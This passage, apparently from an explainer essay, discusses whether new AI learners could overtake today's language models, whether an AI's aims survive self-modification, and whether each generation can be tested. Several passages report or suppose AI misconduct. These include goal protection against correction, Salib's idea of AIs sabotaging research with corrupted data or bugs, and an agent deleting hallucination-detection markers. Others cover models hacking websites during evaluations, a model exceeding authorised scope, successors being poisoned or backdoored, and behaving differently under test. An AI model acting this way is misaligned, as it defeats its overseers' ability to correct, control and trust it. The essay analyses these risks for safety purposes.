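If the inherited knowledge also brings habits that lower the ceiling to 3, most of the benefit disappears. The successor overtakes its predecessor after 3.6 months, only slightly earlier than a successor that starts from nothing does. Soon after month four, the successor that started from nothing is ahead of both.

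Something like this may have happened in Go. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, began by learning from human games. Despite this head start, and although it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, it lost by 89 games to 11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Master also kept handcrafted features from the older program, so we can't tell from the match how much of the difference came from the human games.

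Before AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, the researchers used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings. The new network inherited these settings, but it still began with random weights and had to discover every good move for itself.

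## Could a faster learner overtake today's models?

AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessors in a game with exact rules and almost unlimited practice. A better design could overtake today's language models in a similar way only if these models learn poorly enough to leave room for it. Several prominent researchers think they do, though they disagree about what the better design would look like and how much it would cost.

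### A student instead of an expert

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Today's models resemble the first, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and on variations of them.

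The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a thirteen-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model covers far more subjects and the child also learns from seeing and touching things. Still, Sutskever argues that a teenager knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply.

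Sutskever accepts that evolution did most of the child's learning in advance for vision and movement, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too. One possible obstacle he mentions is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

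Part of the answer may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A value function gives earlier feedback, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks that anything a model can do with a value function, it could also learn to do without one, but more slowly. In terms of the crossing model, value functions would shorten the learning time without changing the ceiling.

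He pictures the first superintelligence as a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. A company would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job. He expects a system that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. Some people took the interview to mean that progress would stop before then, but The Decoder (2025) reports that he corrected this two days after its first article. He wrote that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements, but that something important will still be missing.

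### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero paper, worries more about how far imitation can take a model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can produce broad competence but probably not superhuman ability in many important fields. AI companies have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that data cannot contain theorems nobody has proved yet. A fixed method of generating artificial data helps only for a while, because the model outgrows it. Experience becomes more useful as the learner improves, because a better agent gets into more interesting situations.

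Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in the way people grade models. If an expert judges a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the model cannot benefit from a good idea that the expert doesn't appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the measured strength of a new material. The agents they propose would also learn over months or years, and could accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain.

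Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. It could practice this much because a computer program checked its proofs. This supports the claim that experience can take a system beyond its human data, but AlphaProof was not an efficient learner in Sutskever's sense. It also began with human proofs, so it doesn't show that a system would do better without them.

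Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to do without them. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company's "superlearner" will use no pretraining or imitation, and will discover everything from basic motor skills upwards through its own experience. According to Fortune (2026), many people saw Silver as one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning, which he considered the only way to surpass human knowledge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

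Silver and Sutton also describe the main weakness of reinforcement learning, their own tradition. It mastered Go, chess and StarCraft in simulators with precise rewards, but it did not extend to open-ended problems. Researchers turned to human data because it covered so many tasks. A learner that gives up this data will start with a long period in which it is worse than existing models at nearly everything.

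### Byrnes's cheap new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a small group could build such a learner and that it could need very little computing power. He regards the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning system that starts with more or less random connections. He also notes that the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome and, like Yudkowsky, that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He infers that there is a relatively simple learning method that AI researchers haven't found.

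Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, which gives them a quick start but inherently limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so for a long time it would look useless next to a language model. But once it had learned enough to do original intellectual work, he sees little that would stop it from improving further. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but easy to improve after that.

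He guesses that training such a system from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A single gaming graphics card might be enough, and training might take a couple of weeks. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. This wouldn't require recursive self-improvement, which could only shorten the last part of the process. He expects people to discover the method, using language models as ordinary research tools.

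The cortex is good evidence that a better way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon, since neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and still disagree about what its layers do. Byrnes's estimate that such a method could run on one graphics card seems especially doubtful. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a card with 32 gigabytes. The estimate can be right only if the method needs to store far fewer numbers.

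People who expect gradual progress also object that early, incomplete versions of such a system should already be useful, so others would notice and improve them. Byrnes answers that something specific would have to keep holding these versions back, even after years of work, while still letting them do some impressive things. He can't think of anything that would. But researchers often can't name an obstacle before they reach it, so this is weak evidence for a two-year limit.

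### Copies that pool what they learn

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel pointed out that a fast learner wouldn't have to be a better researcher than people to become superintelligent. A company could put copies of one model into every kind of job, let each copy learn as a new employee does, and then combine what the copies had learned. Even if nobody had used the resulting model to improve its own software, it would be able to do every job in the economy, which no person can.

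Ten thousand copies of a model that each work for a year together gain ten thousand years of experience. Much of this experience will teach the same lessons, so the gain depends on how different the jobs are and whether the company can combine what the copies learn. Merging their notes is easy, though someone has to deal with contradictions. Merging changes to their weights is harder, because even a single model's updates to itself can damage what it knew before, as the experiments with SEAL showed.

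Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but he wouldn't say how rapid, because different parts of the world change at different speeds. He expected companies to specialise. Once one company had used a lot of compute and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, others would prefer not to repeat the effort. Patel replied that a company with a human-like learner could assign a copy to every field. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was strongly against it.

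### A learning rule found by machine

Byrnes expects people to find the better learner. The closest example of a machine finding one is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Silver co-wrote the paper, and Oh is due to run reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

Every reinforcement-learning system needs an update rule, which turns the system's experience into changes to its weights. Researchers had designed the leading rules by hand. DiscoRL searches for a rule at two levels. At the lower level, many agents learn by playing games. At the upper level, a separate network serves as their update rule. It takes an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and calculates targets towards which the agent should adjust. The search changes this network's weights so that the agents trained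 with it collect more reward. People did not define in advance what some of the agents' predictions mean, so the search also determines what is worth predicting.

The researchers discovered one rule using 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, agents trained with this rule scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results. No earlier rule had scored as high, including the one behind MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. The rule also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that the search never used. The ProcGen result matters more than the Atari score because it shows that the search found something about learning in general, not only about Atari.

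People still supplied the games, the rewards, the design of the agents' networks, the form a rule could take and the procedure that improved the upper network. The agents that learned to play well did not then look for a better rule, so there was no self-improvement loop. This kind of search also has to train agents repeatedly, which is practical with video games but not with models that take months to train. DiscoRL is good evidence that a machine can find a better way to learn from experience in games, but it gives little evidence about whether the same approach would find a better way to train a large language model.

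### How well current models learn

When a released model's weights are frozen, most of what it learns in use has to fit into its context, the text it can take into account at one time, or into files it can read later. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that little or no information typically carried over from one conversation to the next. Harnesses with notes and saved tools have improved on this, but *Agent Plasticity* found that the improvement was often only partial in unfamiliar conditions. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he calls continuous learning one of the last missing pieces and points out that people have no separate mode for learning.

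Within a single task, however, current models have become much better learners. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small interactive environments without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* lists a score of 30.16% for that model in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the foundation's standard harness.

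On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The harness matters so much because the model has to remember what it finds out. Suppose it discovers early that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. If the harness later drops that observation to make room for new ones, the model has to discover it again. With a harness that keeps the useful observations and discards the rest, the same weights appear to learn far better.

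Sunehag notes that when people talk about what a model knows, they sometimes mean the trained weights and sometimes the whole workflow around the model. The 62.7% score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% score is more relevant for judging what a company could actually use. The 99.9% score also suggests that most of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of information rather than from failing to understand the environments.

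These results weaken the claim that language models can't learn anything truly new. They don't refute Sutskever's view, because a short game doesn't test whether a system gets better at a job over six months. The models also had an enormous amount of training before playing, and some of their improvement may come from practice on similar games.

### Why today's models might stay ahead

The case against needing a new kind of learner starts from these scores. If a model can learn an unfamiliar environment from its context, and a better harness can preserve what it learns, then memory tools and occasional retraining might be enough.

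Developers also tend to add new methods to existing models. Reinforcement learning was once an alternative to imitating human text and is now a standard stage in training language models. Sutskever has heard that companies use more compute for it than for pretraining. If someone finds a better update rule, a company could use it to continue training its best model, which would improve from its current level instead of starting from a lower one. Sutskever expects the companies' technical approaches to converge eventually. He says that seeing a breakthrough product wouldn't show competitors how it worked, but they would learn that something different was possible.

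By 2025, several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, had roughly matched it without clearly beating it. This could mean that architecture hardly matters and performance depends mostly on scale. But the alternatives also learn by predicting text, so they might share a limitation with the transformer that a different kind of learner would not have.

Companies that already operate at large scale have an advantage over newcomers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms multiply together to increase effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a design that learns a thousand times as efficiently as current ones has an advantage equal to three years of ordinary progress, but a small company could easily need that long to turn a promising experiment into a finished system. If Patel is right about pooling,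 companies whose models are already deployed in millions of places would also collect the most experience.

Patel mentions estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replies that large companies spread their compute over many projects, and that SSI has enough to show whether its ideas work. His reply is reasonable as far as discovery is concerned. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But he admits that more compute helps in building the very best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. A small laboratory might therefore make the discovery and a large one might build the system that overtakes everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver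 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that even Ineffable will depend on Google's infrastructure.

Neither DiscoRL nor the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives produced a general system that started below a leading language model and then passed it. Sceptics can fairly ask for such an example, although AI has only recently become good enough at research for one to be likely.

### Results that would separate the two views

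The most direct evidence for a new design would be that it learns unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples and with less compute than a leading model, when both have equally good harnesses. One good score would not be enough. Sunehag treats a system as clearly better only if it can reach every level of performance the other can, with no more work each time. If a learner starts from nothing, the work of training it must be counted too.

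The advantage would also have to hold at larger scales. Suppose a new learner is ten times as efficient as a transformer in a small experiment, but loses half of its advantage each time the experiment gets ten times larger. Its lead falls from 10 times to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, and at ten thousand times the original scale it is less efficient than the transformer. If the lead held steady or grew, the big companies would have good reason to worry about the new learner or switch to it.

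Continual learning needs a longer test than ARC-AGI-3. One could give a system a hundred different jobs in a row, then compare it with a fresh copy on the next job and retest it on the first. A system that learned the new job faster than the fresh copy and still remembered the old ones would have what Sutskever thinks is missing. If an ordinary language model with a good memory could do this, the case for a new kind of learner would be much weaker.

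Researchers could also train two systems with the same new method, one starting from random weights and the other from an existing model. If the existing model stayed ahead however long they trained, companies could apply the method to the models they already have, and no successor would need to start with less ability. If the system that started from random weights overtook it, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the network trained on human games, Silver would have strong evidence that human data can hold a general learner back.

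Byrnes's prediction will be hard to test until a brain-like system does something that language models can't. He expects superintelligence within two years of that point, so it could then be tested quickly. If the system were still making only modest progress five years later, he would have been wrong about how little work remained, even if he had been right about the cortex.

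## Do a system's aims carry over to what it becomes or builds?

A system that overtakes today's models, by whatever route, may have different aims from theirs, and its aims may also differ from what people intended. An aim here is whatever a system's behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not the system has anything like a human desire.

Suppose a company wants correct software, but training has taught its model to aim for software that passes tests. If the model's successor inherits exactly that aim, the company still doesn't have what it wanted. The company gets correct software if engineers fix the aim in the successor instead of letting it carry over.

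### Protecting an aim

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the system prefers outcomes with higher numbers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

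Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems of any design unless designers counteract them. He allows some exceptions. A system facing shutdown might accept new goals that preserve part of its old ones, and a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

The argument depends on which goals the system uses to judge a change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who found self-modification harmless when an agent judges the future by its current goals. For example, an agent that aims to earn money would judge it terrible to rewrite itself to value doing nothing. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have by then might find the same rewrite excellent, since doing nothing is easy. A third kind of agent ignores the possibility of its goals changing, so it is indifferent to changes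 that damage them.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's own goals. Today's language models have no explicit utility function, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that they behave consistently enough to resemble systems that have one. A system that tries to protect its aims may also lack the knowledge to do so. An agent that rewrites only its harness keeps most of what it learned in training, but changing its weights is riskier. In the SEAL experiments, a model's recall of earlier passages gradually worsened as it learned new ones. Such updates could presumably also weaken a habit of asking permission.

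Goal protection is a problem for people if the goals are slightly wrong, because the system would resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals that give a system no reason to resist updates. It defines a goal as recursively corrigible if a system with that goal accepts updates and any agents the goal gives it a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the second condition, a system that accepts correction could still build a successor that resists it.

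### The self-trust problem

A system that protects its aims needs reason to believe that a modified version will share them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for systems that act only on proof. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains why it looks at proof rather than testing. If every self-modification carries a small, independent chance of ruining the system's goals, the risk builds up. At 1% per change, a system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 changes with its goals intact, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000. Testing on sample problems leaves some such risk at every step, while a valid proof leaves none as long as its axioms are true.

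But Löb's theorem limits this use of proof, as it limits Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Suppose a system is deciding whether to switch on a successor that reasons from the same axioms. It can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, because a successor worth building will find plans that its predecessor didn't think of. The predecessor therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because the two share their axioms, the predecessor would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

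If □*P* means that the axioms prove *P*, Löb's theorem says:

if the axioms prove (□*P* → *P*), then they also prove *P*.

A system with the general guarantee could prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, including 0 = 1. By the theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

A system can safely trust a weaker successor. For instance, it might have an extra axiom stating that everything the successor proves is true. The successor lacks that axiom, so it can only trust something weaker still. A system that started with ten such axioms, one for each level below it, could begin a chain of ten successors, but the last could not approve another. Each generation would be logically weaker than the one before, although the chain was meant to make the systems more capable.

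### How much of it later work resolved

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two partial solutions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Both produce an endless chain of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and presents two that avoid it.

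Another solution is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They then sketch proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. The proof assumes that the agent's success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. If so, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could choose the rewritten agent's behavior from the start.

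Demski and colleagues find this first result unsatisfying because it involves no trust. A single calculation settles every decision in advance, and no powerful real system could carry out such a calculation. In their second result the agent decides case by case, but the proof relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. We can learn little about self-improvement from either result, because a real system would rewrite itself precisely when it can't yet work out the best behaviour.

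An informal follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops the assumption of perfect self-knowledge. It calculates that any error an agent makes in predicting its own later choices carries over in full to the final guarantee and weakens it.

Löb's obstacle is therefore mainly a limit on one style of reasoning, which language models don't use. It won't stop a company or a model from changing a model. The practical problem is still how to have good grounds for trusting a system too capable to predict. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to safety and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every system free to modify itself without restriction, whether a safety property will survive the next change. This is a worst-case result. Programmers can't decide whether an arbitrary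 program will ever stop either, but they write many programs that they know will stop. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise finds that designers can recover guarantees by restricting self-improvement to a bounded setting. That restriction also rules out any improvements outside the setting.

### An AI with its own alignment problem

An AI that builds a separate successor is in much the same position as people who build AI now. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI might recognize this and decline to build one. Salib applies the usual case for fearing advanced AI to an AI that builds another: high capability is compatible with any goal, most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how to make a capable system adopt exactly the goals its builder intended.

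Salib imagines a paper-clip-making system, AI₁, that builds a stronger one, AI₂. AI₁ could copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into AI₂. But if the formula gives each system credit only for the clips it makes itself, AI₁ has created a stronger competitor for the same metal.

AI₁ could instead tie both systems to a shared score. This could also fail, because a system may not end up aiming at what its training rewarded. For example, AI₁ might have earned its rewards by bending metal and come to value bending for its own sake. AI₂ might then discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. AI₂ would be an improvement by the shared score, but a disaster by AI₁'s actual aims.

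Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have observed it in simple systems. Salib cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys earned it no reward. AI₁ can't avoid the problem by copying its real aims into its successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that neither AI₁ nor its makers can read.

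The same applies if AI₁ retrains itself into AI₂. Some other kinds of self-improvement are safer. Exact copies of AI₁ would have the same aims, though they would compete if each wanted to maximise the metal that it bent itself. Salib considers faster hardware fairly low-risk, but an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, and people would have a good chance of noticing that.

Salib argues that whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own aims.

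| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
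| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

The cases in which AI learns to align a successor before it can improve itself look dangerous, because the AI would pass on its own aims whether or not people shared them. Salib replies that these cases are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, and that people, who can already improve AI, should then soon solve alignment too. This part of the argument is weaker, because aligning a successor with an AI's aims may be easier than aligning AI with humanity's. An AI could run thousands of tests that compare a successor's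 choices with its own, and its aims might be simpler than humanity's.

### Would it really decline?

Omohundro and Salib both assume that a system judges changes by its present aims. They disagree about the verdict. Let *V*₀ be what an AI expects to achieve, by its own standards, if it stays as it is. Let *V*₁ be what a stronger successor with the same aims would achieve, and *p* the chance that the successor does share them. If a successor with different aims would achieve nothing of value to the AI, building one is worthwhile when

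*pV*₁ > *V*₀

If the successor would achieve ten times as much, any *p* above 10% is enough. Salib's argument therefore holds only if *p* is low, the gain from improvement is modest, or the AI is already doing well. An AI whose developer plans to replace it next month has a *V*₀ close to zero, so it would lose little by gambling on a successor of its own.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, agrees with Omohundro. It argues that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. But it adds that people may not like the changes, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent doesn't necessarily become kinder.

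An AI might also have no aims that a successor with different values could threaten. This may be true of a model that rewrites a training program because somebody asked it to. Salib's argument excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, though he calls their use in improving AI a serious danger.

The best-supported reply to Salib's prediction is that developers direct the work. Anthropic already uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude, and its models' progress has sped up. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about AIs that can improve themselves on their own initiative. But it suggests that any reluctance an AI has would matter little while people make the decisions and the AI does what they ask.

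Salib accepts that people may push ahead anyway. He suggests that AIs could then work together to stop them, using methods such as corrupting research data or adding bugs to code, and that this might save humanity from building a superintelligence. But a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's research would already have stopped doing what people intended, so if progress did level off for this reason, it would be a sign of an alignment failure in the existing models.

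### Aims that form later

An ordinary successor does most of its learning before its developer releases it, so the developer can first examine how it behaves. A faster-learning successor starts with few abilities and perhaps no settled aims. Its designer can inspect the learning rule, the rewards and the first lessons, but the aims will come from experience the system hasn't had yet.

Early behaviour is a poor guide to a system's aims. An agent that valued keys and an agent that valued open chests would have behaved alike as long as chests outnumbered keys. The difference showed only when the environment changed. A successor that has passed the crossing point will increasingly meet situations that its predecessor never handled. Hidden differences in aims are most likely to appear in those situations, where the predecessor is also least able to judge them.

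Salib also gives a reason to expect such differences. A learner has to make plans, and concrete aims are easier to plan around than abstract ones. It is easier to decide what to do in the morning by considering what there is to eat than by calculating the effect on one's number of descendants. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who value food and sex for their own sake. Learning about evolution did not make them switch to maximising their descendants.

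The aims of the long-lived learners that Silver and Sutton propose would be even harder to settle in advance, because these systems would keep learning for months or years. If a company put copies into different jobs, as Patel suggests, each copy could also pick up different priorities. For example, one might learn to value closing deals in sales and another to value accuracy in accounting. Merging what the copies had learned could then mix their aims along with their skills.

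A new system that starts from random weights need not inherit the old one's flaws, because random weights contain none of them. Research on how traits pass between models suggests that this advantage is real.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from about 12% before the training.

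Harmful traits spread the same way. The researchers also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They filtered numbers with bad associations, such as 666, out of its lists. Students trained on what remained still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for similar models trained on other numbers.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This fits the researchers' explanation that when two networks start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output tends to move its weights towards the other's, so it picks up traits unrelated to the data. Imitation doesn't move the weights in this way when the networks start from different weights.

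A developer that starts each model from the previous model's weights and trains it on that model's output therefore can't rely on filtering to remove unwanted traits. A successor that starts from fresh random weights should not inherit traits this way. But any successor can still pick up faults that are visible in its training, such as a grader's preference for confident answers.

The experiments used simple traits and training data from a single teacher. A real training run mixes data from many sources, which may dilute the effect, and it is much less clear how strongly traits would pass from model to model under those conditions.

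### Drift and corruption over many rounds

Research on longer chains has only begun. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which alignment-related results shifted over a limited sequence of updates. It also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which automatic measures stopped being valid as the systems evolved. The two findings are more worrying together, because an invalid measure can't reveal a shift. The survey leaves open what happens over longer sequences.

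It also points out that a system that can revise its own improvement process can revise the safeguards. The system might relax the standard for accepting a change, or try kinds of change that the old process excluded. Any guarantee about the old process then needs checking again. In a small example of this kind of safeguard failure, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment removed the markers used to detect made-up tool use.

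At least one commercial successor has fallen short of what its developer intended. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. It is encouraging that OpenAI caught the problem before release. The case would be evidence of drift between generations only if GPT-6 Astra had done better on the same tests. It would be evidence against AI-built successors only if AI's part in the development had caused the fault.

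Ord raises the worse possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. A model that writes training code, produces data and grades answers has many opportunities to do this. Anthropic describes an accidental version, in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

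The harm depends on how often corruption is repaired as well as how often it occurs. Suppose that in each round a sound line of models has a probability *c* of becoming corrupted, and a corrupted line has a probability *d* of being detected and repaired. In the long run, the line is corrupted for a fraction *c*/(*c* + *d*) of the time. With invented values of 2% for *c* and 20% for *d*, that is about 9%. If *d* falls to 1%, it is two-thirds, and if repair is impossible, every line is eventually corrupted for good. Deliberate corruption is therefore worse than accidental drift, because a model that corrupted its successors on purpose would have reason to hide it, which lowers *d*.

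### Using AI to improve alignment

The same loop could also make each generation safer than the last. Anthropic considers it possible that models will be aligned enough and good enough at research to find alignment methods that people have not found, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find any.

Better alignment research can keep a long chain safe only if it reduces the risk per round fast enough. At a constant 2% per round with no repair, the chance of corruption reaches 45% after 30 rounds. If the research halves the risk each round, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the total chance never exceeds about 4%, however many rounds follow. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk in round *n* is 2%/*n*, it shrinks towards zero, but the total chance of corruption still approaches 100% as the rounds continue without end, though extremely slowly.

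The best-known test of automated alignment research is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%. For example, with a floor of 60 points and a ceiling of 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

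The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people each working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. This makes the comparison less impressive as a measure of skill, but that may not matter to a company that wants more alignment research, since it can buy agent hours far more easily than it can hire experts.

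However, current models are strongest at tasks where they work towards a fixed score. A method may raise such a score for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, which may be why this result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Deciding what to measure is also among the hardest parts of alignment research.

Relying on AI for this work is also circular, because agents with bad aims could withhold useful ideas or favour methods with flaws that suit them. An AI with Salib's worries would have a motive to work hard on aligning successors with itself rather than with people. General methods might serve both purposes, since a technique for giving a system chosen aims could work whoever chooses them. People would still have to check that the technique works. They could do so in the April experiment because they had the correct answers, but nobody could calculate the ceiling for a successor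 that outperforms everyone who might supply those answers.

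## Can each step be tested and supervised in time?

People can test a system even if they couldn't have produced its best work themselves, as long as the system doesn't change during testing and they have enough time. The three routes differ a lot in how well they meet these two conditions.

When training ends, a new model's weights stop changing, and the developer can test the model for as long as it likes before anyone uses it. The deadline for testing is the first internal use rather than the public release, because a model can start helping with its successor as soon as the company's own researchers have it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, includes Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause lasting damage. They include poisoning the training data of future models and planting backdoors in code, both of which a model could do before any customer had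 seen it.

A self-editing system may have no such stopping point. If it rewrites its harness as it works, the version that passed a test may be replaced within a day. People can read a harness edit because it is ordinary text and code, but nobody will read thousands of them a day. Changes to the weights can't be read that way, so people have to look for their effects on behaviour. A designer can create a stopping point by having a separate program test every edit before it takes effect, as long as the system can't rewrite that program.

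A faster-learning successor is easiest to test at the start, when there is least to find. In the crossing example, a successor that passed every test on its first day, at level 0.5, would overtake its predecessor in month four and reach level 3 about three and a half months later.

### What a passed test shows

Testers need tasks that a system fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and METR had too few of those left for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

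Rare faults are hard to rule out because a system can pass many tests without showing them. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that does a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

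Thezvi recounts a case of this kind at Anthropic. In one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If each incident was a single run, about one run in 47,000 went wrong, and a sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including one.

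More test runs don't help if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Monitoring in real use can catch behaviour the tests missed, but only after it has happened.

### Letting each generation supervise the next

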